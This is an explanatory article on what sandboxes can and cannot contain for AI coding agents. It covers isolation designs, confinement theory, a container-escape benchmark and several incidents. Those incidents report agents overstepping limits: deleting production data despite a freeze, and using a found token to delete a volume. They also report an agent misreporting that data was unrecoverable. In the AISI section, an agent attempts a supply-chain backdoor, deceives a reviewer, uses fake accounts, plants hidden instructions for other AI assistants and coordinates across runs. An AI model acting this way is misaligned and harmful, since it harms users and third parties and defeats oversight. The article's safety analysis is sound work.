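# What a sandbox can and cannot contain when AI agents use shared services and production systems

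## What a sandbox isolates and what lies outside it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model picks an action, a program called the harness carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. A coding agent usually has a command line among its tools, so it can write and run almost any program, and in most set-ups nobody reads the commands first. Some of those commands will be wrong, so developers run the agent's code in a sandbox, a restricted environment separated from the host machine. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual life cycle, in which the harness creates the sandbox from an image that holds the required software, executes the agent's commands inside it, and removes it when the task ends. A run is one agent's attempt at one task, from start to termination.

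The main benefit of a sandbox is that it can be deleted. If an agent wrecks its own file system, the developer loses one run, and the next run starts from the same clean image. This protection covers only what is on the disposable machine. Agents also download packages, publish code, update databases and send messages. These actions affect other computers, which keep running after the sandbox is deleted.

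### Separating code from its host

Programs rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to allocate memory, open files and pass data to devices. They request these services through system calls. Host isolation separates the code in a sandbox from the files, processes and kernel of the machine it runs on. The main designs differ in which kernel handles the sandboxed code's system calls.

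A container is a group of ordinary processes whose view of the system is restricted by the host's kernel. Linux does this with namespaces, which give the processes their own file tree and list of running programs and hide those of other containers. Containers start fast and use little memory, but their system calls still go to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a process escape the container.

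A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that provides virtual hardware to this guest system, separates the guest from the host. Virtual machines start more slowly than containers and use more memory. A micro virtual machine (microVM), such as Firecracker, keeps the separate kernel but drops most of the virtual hardware, so its start-up time is closer to a container's. gVisor, which falls between containers and virtual machines, is a program that stands in for the kernel and handles most system calls itself.

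Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured the difference on five products with their default settings. When queried from inside the sandbox, the container product, Daytona, returned the host's exact kernel version string, while the three microVM products each returned a different one. During a light workload, 57 distinct kinds of system call reached the host from the container, 33 from gVisor, and between 5 and 22 from the microVMs. A smaller number means that less of the host's kernel is open to the code in the sandbox. But the type of barrier alone does not determine how much of the kernel is exposed. Of 14 kernel functions involved in past attacks, one microVM product left 12 reachable and another left 7, compared with 11 for the container. The paper gives no overall ranking because operators weigh such measures differently. Containers remain common. *SideKernel*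 (2026), a comparison of coding-agent sandboxes by the developer of one of them, lists several that share the host's kernel.

### The network as a separate control

All of these barriers end at the edge of the machine. An agent in a microVM with a network connection can order from a web shop just as it could from a laptop, and the shop's server will fill the order no matter how good the hypervisor is.

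Egress is the network traffic that leaves a sandbox. Operators control it with a network policy, which sets which outside addresses the sandbox may contact and how. A common form is the allowlist, which names the permitted hosts and blocks the rest. Network access is separate from host isolation. An operator can give a strongly isolated sandbox an open internet connection, or run a weak container with no connection, which cannot send an email whatever the state of its kernel. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction. It compares an agent's files to storage, and its gateway, the component that passes messages in and out, to the network interface. The assistants in the study also hold keys to email, calendars and other accounts, because users want them to act there.

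### Three kinds of state

Guo and colleagues divide what an agent can change into local state and remote state. Local state is the files and running processes in the agent's sandbox. Remote state belongs to a service provider, and the agent can change it only through that provider's interface. An operator who runs many sandboxes at once needs to divide remote state further.

- **State that disappears with the sandbox.** This covers the working copy of the code, installed programs, temporary files and running processes.
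- **State shared with other sandboxes.** It sits on shared services, the systems that several sandboxes can reach. Examples are a cache of compiled files, a common test database, and a package proxy, an internal server that fetches software packages from public registries and hands them to sandboxes. The operator usually owns these systems and can wipe them, but a wipe does not recall what another run has already taken from them.
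- **External state.** The remaining data and conditions on systems that outlive the sandbox belong here: a production database, a public code repository, a person's inbox, a bank balance.

An action is containable if all its effects disappear when the operator discards the sandbox and nobody outside has been affected by then. Suppose an agent starts a small website inside its sandbox and a colleague opens the page. Everything the agent made will disappear with the sandbox, but the colleague has already read the page and may have acted on it. A heavy calculation can likewise slow a neighbouring sandbox on the same hardware until a test there fails, and the failure stays in the neighbour's results after the calculation ends.

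Restoring a sandbox to an earlier checkpoint, like discarding it, does not undo changes to remote services. Guo and colleagues describe a data-cleaning agent that updates records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Restoring the sandbox to a point before this work removes the report but leaves the new records in place, so the local files no longer match the database. They compared four existing systems that checkpoint sandboxes and found that all four restore local files and processes, but none restores the state of a remote service. Undoing a remote change takes a new request to the service, if the service offers a way to reverse it.

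### Confinement and non-interference

Computer scientists studied this problem long before AI agents existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs a program written by somebody else and must give it private data. The confinement problem is how to stop the program from passing that data to the program's owner. Lampson listed possible leaks and sorted them into three groups. Storage channels are places the program can write to and an outsider can later read, such as a file. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services, in which it could encode a few bits. Covert channels are not meant to carry information at all. For example, a program can vary its load on the machine, and another program can read the pattern from changes in the machine's speed.

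Lampson's first rule is total isolation, which means that a confined program calls no other program. This is enough to ensure confinement, but he called it "quite impractical" because even routine requests to the operating system can leak data. His second rule, transitivity, says that if a confined program calls a program the customer does not trust, the called program must be confined too. The customer trusts a program if they believe it will neither leak the data nor help the caller leak it.

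Lampson was concerned with secrecy, but an agent's operator also has to worry about damage. Much of his analysis still applies, because a shared cache or a request to a server can carry an unwanted change as easily as a secret. Some channels also still take more overhead to close than others. Lecture notes from Portland State University (2007) quote Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson. Lipner judged that systems could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels would reduce performance unreasonably. The notes trace covert channels to the sharing of resources, which also lets one machine run many sandboxes efficiently.

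Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave an exact condition for one party having no effect on another. They modelled a system as a machine that several users operate by issuing commands. A history *w* is the sequence of all commands so far, each with the name of the user who issued it. Let *a* be the agent. Write purge(*w*, *a*) for the same history with the agent's commands struck out, and see(*w*, *u*) for what user *u* observes after the history *w*. The agent does not interfere with the outsiders if

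see(*w*, *u*) = see(purge(*w*, *a*), *u*)

for every history *w* and every outsider *u*. In words: outsiders observe the same thing whether or not the agent's actions are in the history.

In one history of three commands, a customer looks up a price, the agent changes it, and the customer looks it up again. Removing the agent's command changes what the customer sees the second time, so the condition fails. If the agent had instead deleted a file in its own sandbox, the customer would see the same price twice with or without that command. The condition must hold for every history, so one like the first is enough to break it.

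Any useful network access breaks non-interference towards the network. A request that changes a remote record has a direct effect outside the sandbox. A request that only reads still uses some of the server's capacity and adds a line to its log, so an outside administrator who checks the log sees something different. Non-interference restricts only what flows out of the sandbox, so an operator can still load packages and documents before the run and then cut the connection. The condition fails once the agent can request something itself, because the request sends information out.

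Taken literally, the condition also forbids the agent from delivering its work, since a developer who receives a patch observes something that would not exist without the agent. Haigh and Young later developed a version that fits this situation better. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) adopts their definition and derives conditions on individual actions that guarantee it. Rushby's example is an encryption device with an unprotected side and a network side. Data must pass from one to the other, but only through the encryption unit or a bypass for message headers. A policy for a coding agent can take the same form, with changes reaching the main repository only through a human reviewer. Such a policy does not specify what the reviewer must do, which Rushby treats as a separate problem, so a reviewer who approves every change still satisfies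 it.

### Transitive reach

Rushby draws such policies as graphs, with an arrow for each direct flow that the policy allows. The same device shows how far an agent's effects can spread. Draw a point for each system, and an arrow from *x* to *y* if *x* can change something on *y* or cause *y* to act. The transitive reach of a sandbox is everything that lies at the end of some path of arrows starting from it. To compute it, begin with the set R₁ of systems that the sandbox can affect directly. Add every system that a member of the set can affect, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. In symbols, with N(R) for all the systems that members of R can affect directly:

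Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ N(Rₖ), stopping when Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ

Consider a sandbox A whose allowlist names two hosts, a package proxy P and a build cache C. The other two systems are the public web W and a second sandbox B, which belongs to a different run. There are five arrows:

- A → P: A requests packages.
- A → C: A stores compiled files.
- P → W: the proxy contacts public registries.
- P → B: the second sandbox installs what the proxy delivers.
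- C → B: the second sandbox reuses files from the cache.

The first round gives R₁ = {P, C}. The second adds what the proxy and the cache can affect, so R₂ = {P, C, W, B}. The third adds nothing, so the transitive reach has four entries, compared with two in the allowlist. The transitive reach includes the second sandbox, B, even though no network rule lets A contact B. B itself opens connections to the proxy and the cache, and A's effects reach B through those services.

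If the operator now makes the cache read-only for A, the arrow from A to C disappears and the reach shrinks to {P, W, B}. The reach still includes the second sandbox, through the proxy.

The calculation gives an upper limit on reach. Goguen and Meseguer objected that methods of this type report many flows that cannot occur, and someone must then examine them all. For example, a well-built proxy fetches packages and delivers them unaltered, and no request from A can make it do anything else. An operator who trusts the proxy in Lampson's sense can remove both arrows that leave it. The original reach then shrinks to {P, C, B}, or to {P} if the cache is also read-only. This result depends on the proxy's software working as intended. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in an OpenAI evaluation with no direct internet access reached the internet through an unknown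 flaw in a package proxy.

### One coding task, eight actions

To illustrate the categories, suppose an online shop has been refunding some cancelled orders twice, and a developer asks an agent to find the error and put things right. The agent has a sandbox, a package proxy, a build cache shared with other runs, and keys to the code repository, the mail service and two production APIs, which are interfaces that let programs change live systems real users depend on. One API connects to the order database and the other to the payment company.

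| Action | What disappears with the sandbox | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Delete old build files from the working copy | The deletion, along with the whole copy | Nothing |
| Install a testing library through the proxy | The library and any processes it started | The proxy's stored copy, entries in its log, and possibly a higher download count at the public registry |
| Write compiled files to the shared cache | The agent's own copies | The cache entries, and anything other runs have built from them |
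| Look up the payment company's host name | The answer | A stored answer and a log entry at the name server |
| Push the corrected code to the repository | The local version history | The new branch, colleagues' copies of it, and any automatic tests it set off |
| Correct a customer's order in the production database | The agent's notes on the change | The new value, and every decision that staff or programs have based on it |
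| Email the customer an explanation | The draft | The message in the customer's inbox, and what the customer now believes |
| Charge the customer's card to recover the second refund | The script that made the request | The charge, at the payment company and at the bank |

The sandbox can contain only the first action, and only if the working copy is separate from the original files. Developers sometimes connect a folder on their own machine to the sandbox for convenience. Deleting files in that folder deletes the originals, and host isolation does not prevent this because the developer deliberately gave the sandbox access to the folder.

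Installing a library and looking up a name feel like local actions, so programmers can easily overlook the traces they leave on remote systems. These traces are usually harmless, but a package may run its own set-up script, which has the same network access as the agent. By definition, a remote log entry makes an action uncontainable just as a card payment does, so operators have to judge the size of the effect separately. Lampson similarly suggested that a customer willing to accept some leakage could limit the capacity of a covert channel instead of closing it.

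The cache entry affects people who have nothing to do with refunds. If the agent compiled the files from a half-finished correction, another agent may use them an hour later and spend its run looking for an error that is not in its own code. This is cross-sandbox interference, in which one sandboxed run affects another through something both use, and it can happen without bad intent on either side.

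Pushing the code can have more effects than the table shows. Many repositories run automatic jobs on each push, and some of those jobs use keys that the agent does not have, such as a key for publishing a new version of the shop. The graph shows this as an arrow from the repository to the live website.

The agent can change the database, send the email and make the charge without exploiting a flaw in any system. It uses keys that the developer supplied, and each service works as intended. If the agent misread the records and the customer received only one refund, the shop has taken back money it owed the customer. Discarding the sandbox then makes matters worse, because the agent's notes may contain the only convenient list of the orders it handled. An operator who wants to keep that list needs a log outside the sandbox.

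### Escape to the host

Much of the published testing of sandboxes concerns whether code can break out onto the host. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, SandboxEscapeBench. The researchers come from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They run the model in a container inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still confined to the virtual machine. The model succeeds if it reads a particular file on the virtual machine, which serves as the host. Of the 18 scenarios, 4 concern the software that manages groups of containers, 8 the software that runs a single container, and 6 the kernel. The researchers put a known weakness into each scenario and tell the model that escape is the goal.

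In the first round, each model had five attempts per scenario. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about half of their attempts overall (the paper gives both 49% and 56% for Opus 4.5). They did well where the weakness was a common configuration mistake, succeeded in 40% of attempts at the middle level of difficulty, and failed at the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost around a dollar. Within months, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had solved every scenario at least once, with a limit on text processed per attempt forty times higher than in the first round. In all 14 of its failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, which Marchand and colleagues attribute to the model's destructive exploits.

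These figures are weak evidence of how often an agent would escape from a well-kept system, because the weaknesses were deliberate, nobody was monitoring, and the models were told to break out. They do support the advice of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which Marchand and colleagues cite, that a container alone is not a strong boundary and that operators should treat a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it.

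An escape matters for remote effects because it lets the agent reach the host and, through it, every system the host can contact, perhaps with keys the agent did not have in the sandbox. But the benchmark does not measure remote effects. The models had a working internet connection throughout, and the score depends only on the file, so a model that emailed a thousand strangers without leaving its container would score zero.

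## Coding agents that deleted production data through valid credentials

A coding agent with a valid credential can damage remote data without escaping from its sandbox. The credential is often a token, a long string of characters that a program attaches to each request. The server looks up the account behind the token, checks whether that account may perform the operation, and if so performs it. It doesn't check why the request was made, so it handles a valid request to delete a database the same way whether the owner wants the data gone or an agent has misread its task.

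### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a platform where people build and publish software by describing it to an agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, used it in July 2025 to build an app around a database of business contacts. On the ninth day he found that the records had disappeared, although he had ordered a "code and action freeze", during which the agent was to change nothing. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent also had the written directive "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. Lemkin gave the same number in a video that also covered made-up records, so some of the warnings may have been about those records rather than the freeze.

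In messages that appear in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push`. In this project, the command called Drizzle, a tool that keeps a database's structure in line with the code. Prisma, which makes a similar tool, explains that push commands change a database to match the structure recorded in the code and are meant for development. If the code no longer describes a table, a push can delete the table and all its data.

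The cause of the deletion is the least certain part, because the agent's explanation is inconsistent. It wrote that it ran the command after the database had appeared empty, and that Drizzle had reported "No changes detected". A push that finds no differences changes nothing, and a command run on an empty database cannot have emptied it. Some earlier command may have deleted the data. The deletion itself is more certain. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that the agent had "deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible.

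The agent reported losing records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, and SaaStr gives the same figures. The agent also falsely told Lemkin that the records could not be recovered because it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his 19 July post saying that "the rollback did work". SaaStr also says the recovery succeeded, and adds that the agent's false answer nearly prevented it.

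The rollback probably worked because Replit's apps at that time kept their databases with another company, Neon. According to Neon (2025), its storage system keeps a history of all changes, typically for up to seven days, and Replit can return a database to any moment in that period. A command that deletes records adds a change to the history and leaves the older entries in place. Replit had launched a rollback feature built on this in May, and had written in its introductory guide that a rollback also reverses database changes (The Stack, 2025). Masad's explanation, reported in TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, was that the agent did not have access to the right internal documents.

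A perfect sandbox around the agent's code would not have saved the records, because the command would still have run on Neon's servers. The agent needed a database connection to build an app that stores data, and Replit gave each app only one database. Replit's *Development and production databases* confirms that development work and the published app used to share it. A separate development database would have prevented the loss, and Replit introduced one after the incident. Replit's agent can now read production data but cannot change it directly. If the agent removes a table from the development database, publishing the app can still remove that table from production, but only after Replit flags the change and the user approves it.

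### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles, and it kept its data on Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, the Cursor editor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was working for PocketOS in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The founder, Crane, described what happened the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent ran into credentials that did not match and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a service's data.

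The agent searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line program. The agent used it to send a single `volumeDelete` request with the identifier of the volume that held the production database. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway's account of the incident, reproduces the request and confirms that the server treated it like any other authenticated command.

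Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it permits everything, and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. Crane's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab conceded that the steps for creating it did not make the choice obvious.

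Both accounts can be right, because the narrower tokens restrict where the holder can act, while Crane wanted to restrict what the holder can do there. A token limited to staging would have stopped this deletion, but it would have been useless for managing the production site's domains. That job could have been done with a token limited to production, but by Abdelwahab's description, such a token would not have prevented the holder from deleting the production volume.

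Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the interface that the agent used deleted the volume immediately. The deletion also erased Railway's ordinary backups of the volume, and the newest copy that Crane could still restore was three months old. He spent Saturday helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while drivers arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of them. After the old copy was restored, companies that had joined in the past three months were missing from PocketOS's database, but the payment service Stripe was still billing them.

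On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). Abdelwahab states that the customer has all of it back. Before the recovery, the rental companies had worked through a weekend without it.

A sandbox might have prevented this deletion by keeping the token away from the agent. Abdelwahab writes that the token was on the user's own machine, so an agent working in a sandbox that held only the files for its task might never have found it. But Crane does not specify whether the file containing the token belonged to the same project. If it did, a sandbox with a full copy of the project would have included the token, and isolating the agent's code would not have stopped the request. Blocking Railway's address would have stopped it, but the agent may have needed that address for its work in staging.

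### Amazon Web Services, December 2025

The third event became public in February 2026, when the Financial Times published *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. They described a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, deal with a problem, and it chose to "delete and re-create the environment", according to the Financial Times report quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

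Amazon replied the next day, confirming an interruption in December but calling it brief and extremely limited. It said that only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, had failed, in one of 39 regions. Amazon attributed the failure to a misconfigured role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. It argued that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. The reply does not include the length of the interruption or what happened to the environment, so those details come only from the newspaper's sources. Neither the newspaper nor Amazon mentions lost customer data.

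The two accounts nearly agree on permissions. Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer in this case had "broader permissions than expected". Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access.

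The newspaper also reported a second incident, which The Decoder links to another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. In its published reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false." The newspaper quotes a narrower denial, that the incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Too little is public to draw conclusions from this incident.

If the press account of the December interruption is right, a sandbox around Kiro's code would not have prevented it, because the command to delete the environment took effect on Amazon's cloud systems, under permissions that came with the engineer's role. A sandbox without that role would have prevented the interruption, but it would also have stopped Kiro from repairing anything on the live service.

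### Agent error and excessive permission

Amazon blames excessive permissions. The newspaper's sources put more weight on the agent and on the engineers who left it unsupervised, and one senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Both explanations can be true, because the damage would probably not have happened if either cause had been absent. A careful engineer with Crane's token would not have deleted a volume to fix a login problem, and the agent could not have deleted the production volume if its token had worked only in staging. Testing the two explanations requires different evidence.

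Comparing an agent's actions with its instructions can provide evidence that the agent erred. Replit's agent violated a written ban, and Lemkin reported that it broke the freeze again on 20 July, seconds after he had complained that nobody could enforce one. At PocketOS, the agent searched for a credential outside its task and did not check which environment the volume belonged to. Kiro's actions can't be compared this way because nobody has published the instructions it received.

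A credential has excessive permissions when it allows more than the work requires. The clearest case is PocketOS, where a token for managing domains could also delete a database. The token had carried that permission since Crane created it, without causing harm, because a program written to manage domains never sends a request to delete a volume. An agent, however, can compose any request the interface accepts. Abdelwahab similarly contrasts a person who knows why they are running a command with an agent that works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. Permissions that were tolerable for a fixed script therefore become dangerous when an agent can use them, even if the agent rarely makes mistakes.

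This also weakens Amazon's argument. A person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but we do not know from this how often people do. To distinguish between the explanations, Amazon would have to compare how often engineers and agents with the same role issue destructive commands on live systems. Its logs may allow such a count, but Amazon has published neither a count nor its internal report on the incident.

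The agents' confessions are poor evidence for either explanation. Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked", and the agent at PocketOS wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane treats this text as an admission on the record, but a language model writes such an account after the event, in answer to an accusing question, and can produce a plausible one even when it doesn't match what caused the action. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback while confessing to the deletion.

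A log of commands in order, the full instructions and a record of what the credential allowed would be far more reliable evidence. Railway has published the request and the token's scope for the PocketOS case. The Replit record has gaps because, as The Stack noted, Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. The Stack also doubted that a hurriedly built test project should be called "production", which affects how much the loss mattered but not how it happened.

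All three companies responded with controls outside the model: separate databases at Replit, delayed deletion at Railway, and review by a colleague at Amazon. This does not prove that permissions were the main cause, because a company can change permissions within days but may be unable to retrain the model. Replit's agent ran on Anthropic's models in Lemkin's project, so Replit could not retrain them itself. A more reliable agent makes a bad request less likely, while a narrower credential makes the request fail whatever prompted it, as does a credential broker that adds keys only to approved requests. Crane made the same distinction when he called written rules for agents "advisory, not enforcing".

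### Backups that the same credential can delete

A backup protects data from an agent only if the agent's credential cannot delete the backup too. Let *K* be the set of all copies of some data, including the live one, and let D(*c*) be the set of copies that someone holding the credential *c* can delete. The holder can destroy the data completely if

*K* ⊆ D(*c*)

that is, if every copy is within the credential's reach. Making more copies does not help if they all fall inside D(*c*). Ten backups on a volume disappear as fast as one when a single request deletes the volume. One copy outside D(*c*) is enough to prevent total loss, although anything newer than that copy is still at risk.

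PocketOS had four kinds of copy, and they fared differently.

| Copy | Where it was | After the agent's request |
|---|---|---|
| Live database | Production volume | Gone |
| Railway's ordinary backups | The same volume, by Crane's account | No longer available to Crane |
| Older backup | Crane does not specify | Survived, but lacked three months of data |
| Railway's disaster backups | Another site, under Railway's control | Survived |

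Railway keeps disaster backups in case its hardware or a whole data centre fails. These backups also helped against an agent because the customer's token gave no control over them. For the first 30 hours, Crane did not know whether Railway could recover the data this way, so he could not plan around it. Abdelwahab adds that the request made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the website, which leaves open whether Railway could still have retrieved some of them.

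Before the incident, a Railway customer, tlonny, had already raised this weakness in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*. The customer often wiped test volumes and feared that accidentally wiping the production volume would delete its backups too. Railway now states in its documentation that volume backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume. To protect against deletion, Railway recommends logical dumps, which export the database's contents to a file.

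If the customer keeps the dump on a second volume in the same account, an agent with an account-wide token can delete both volumes with two requests. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes backup vaults that hold copies independently of the volume, so a customer who loses the volume can still restore the data. But an agent whose credential can delete from both the vault and the volume can still delete every copy. It is safer to keep backups in a separate account whose keys the agent never sees, using a backup program that can add copies there but cannot remove them.

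A delay before deletion can give similar protection without a second account. After the incident, Railway extended its 48-hour grace period to requests like the agent's and delayed the deletion of backups. Crane alerted the company within ten minutes, so two days would have been more than enough. The delay works only if it covers every destructive operation and the agent cannot use its credential to end it early. In May 2026 another customer reported replacing a database volume by accident (muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*). According to a reply on Railway's forum, the grace period applies to deleted volumes but apparently not to wiped ones.

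Deleting data inside a database is a separate danger from deleting the volume that stores it. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased tables with a database command asked for the kind of recovery that PocketOS had received. A reply called these "two very different scenarios" because Railway keeps its snapshot for deletions of the volume itself. Lemkin's records were also deleted from within a database that still existed, so he needed a history of its contents. A live replica, a second database that continuously copies the first, cannot replace that history because it copies the deletion too.

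Even a complete backup restores only the data. It does not cancel a bill that Stripe has sent or provide a car to a driver whose booking the rental company could not find. Those effects require compensating actions, such as a refund, on systems the backup does not cover.

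## The UK AI Security Institute's test of July 2026: a sandbox that held while the internet was open

The agents in the Replit, PocketOS and Amazon cases used credentials that somebody had already created. An agent with an open internet connection can also create its own, because many websites give an account to anyone who fills in a form. Agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested in July 2026 did this, and one of them used its accounts to try to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August, no agent broke out or tried to break out of its sandbox during the test.

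### Two simulated networks and an open connection

AISI measures how well models carry out cyberattacks on cyber ranges, which are networks built to imitate an organisation's real systems. The agent receives a capture-the-flag challenge, where it must retrieve a protected piece of data from the range, and works on it alone over many steps. In this exercise, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs to compare a new range with an existing one.

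The agents worked in virtual machines that isolated them from the rest of AISI's systems. AISI deliberately gave them access to the whole internet, partly so they could download tools and partly because a human attacker would have it too. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. The public cannot use the models in this configuration. AISI's other evaluations already had finer-grained network rules.

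AISI went through the runs for unsanctioned actions, meaning actions outside the scope of the test, and found 19 of them in 10 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions came from one Mythos 5 agent's long effort, so they were not 19 separate attacks. The table is also a poor comparison of the models. *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (The Hacker News, 2026) points out that AISI has not established that it tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol under matching conditions.

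### An attack on a stranger's project

After failing with the methods the exercise intended, the agent began the most serious sequence by wrongly concluding that an outsider's code repository belonged to the system it had to attack. It inferred this because a machine in the range regularly connected to GitHub, a website where developers publish code and work on it together, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). The Hacker News traces the error to coincidences, such as a repository name that contained a word from the range's theme.

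The agent planned to add malicious code to the project, wait for a machine in the range to install the next update, and then take control of that machine. On a graph of transitive reach, this path leaves the sandbox, passes through a public repository and returns to the range, but the last link did not exist because the project had nothing to do with AISI. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it would instead have compromised the project's other developers and anyone who later downloaded the finished program.

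The agent offered its code as a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainer can accept or refuse, and hid the malicious part behind a working bug fix. Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, publicly warned the maintainer. The agent denied the charge and rewrote the history of its contribution. It then used a second account, posing as an independent user of the software, to vouch for the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, which draws on a Reuters interview, reports that Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his own judgement. He ran the code in his own sandbox and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer closed the request. According to The Hacker News, the agent spent 34 hours on the attempt. It also sent messages and files to developers under false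 names, and planted hidden instructions where other people's AI coding assistants might read and follow them.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were of a different type. A tunnelling service accepts an outgoing connection from a private machine and gives that machine a public address, so outsiders can reach it. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, GPT-5.6 Sol registered with six providers of tunnels and domain names and used them to expose an attack server to the internet. The attack failed because the server was on a port that no real system would have queried. Four runs of Mythos 5 also opened tunnels. A sandbox that may open any outgoing connection can also let outsiders send traffic in, which an operator can overlook by thinking of egress only as outgoing traffic.

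### GitHub as a link between separate runs

The runs had separate machines, but all of them could reach GitHub. iTnews reports that one Mythos 5 agent published the login details of its GitHub account so that other agents on the same challenge could find them, and later added written instructions for working together. AISI found that later agents discovered and used the accounts and materials. They may have found the messages because agents with the same task are likely to search for the same words. The volume of material may also have helped, as Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* counts 145 repositories created by a single run.

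The first agent can change something on GitHub, and what it leaves there can affect what a later agent does. The build cache in the online-shop example linked runs in the same way, but AISI could not wipe GitHub and needed the company's help to remove what its agents had left. This can also happen through internal services, as it did that month when agents in an OpenAI evaluation exchanged messages through an internal package server.

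The runs also fail Goguen and Meseguer's condition for non-interference. If we remove the first agent's commands from the history, a later agent finds no account to log in to, so it observes something different. The two machines did not have to exchange traffic directly or run at the same time for this to happen.

Contact of this kind makes the test's statistics less reliable. Nine of the 43 runs, or 21%, went wrong. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 11% to 35%. But an agent that finds a working account may use it even if it would never have registered one itself. If some of the nine runs went wrong for this reason, they count as fewer than nine separate observations, and the interval should be wider. The challenge scores are also less reliable, because an agent that builds on what another left behind is not showing only its own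 ability.

Giving the agents read-only access to GitHub would have removed the first arrow and stopped the pull request, and they could still have downloaded tools. An allowlist that only names hosts cannot allow reading while blocking writing, because the agents fetch code and post messages on the same site.

### Effects that outlasted the virtual machines

AISI writes that agents often explore a sandbox to learn what they can access, but that none of the agents in this test tried to break out or attack AISI's systems. The incident is therefore little evidence of how strong the virtual machines were. The agents could reach GitHub from inside the sandbox, so they could do everything described above without leaving it.

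The unsanctioned activity ran from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run and isolated the machines.

Stopping the machines cut off whatever still depended on them, such as a tunnel into a sandbox. It had no effect on the pull request, the false accounts or the messages to developers, which were on other companies' servers. AISI and GitHub removed what the agent had left on the site and notified the users it had dealt with, and AISI contacted other affected parties. These compensating actions could not give back the time that Demir and the maintainer had spent on the dispute.

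AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the same actions as having "impacted real people and organizations". Both statements can be true, because a maintainer can lose hours to a fake contributor without any machine being infected.

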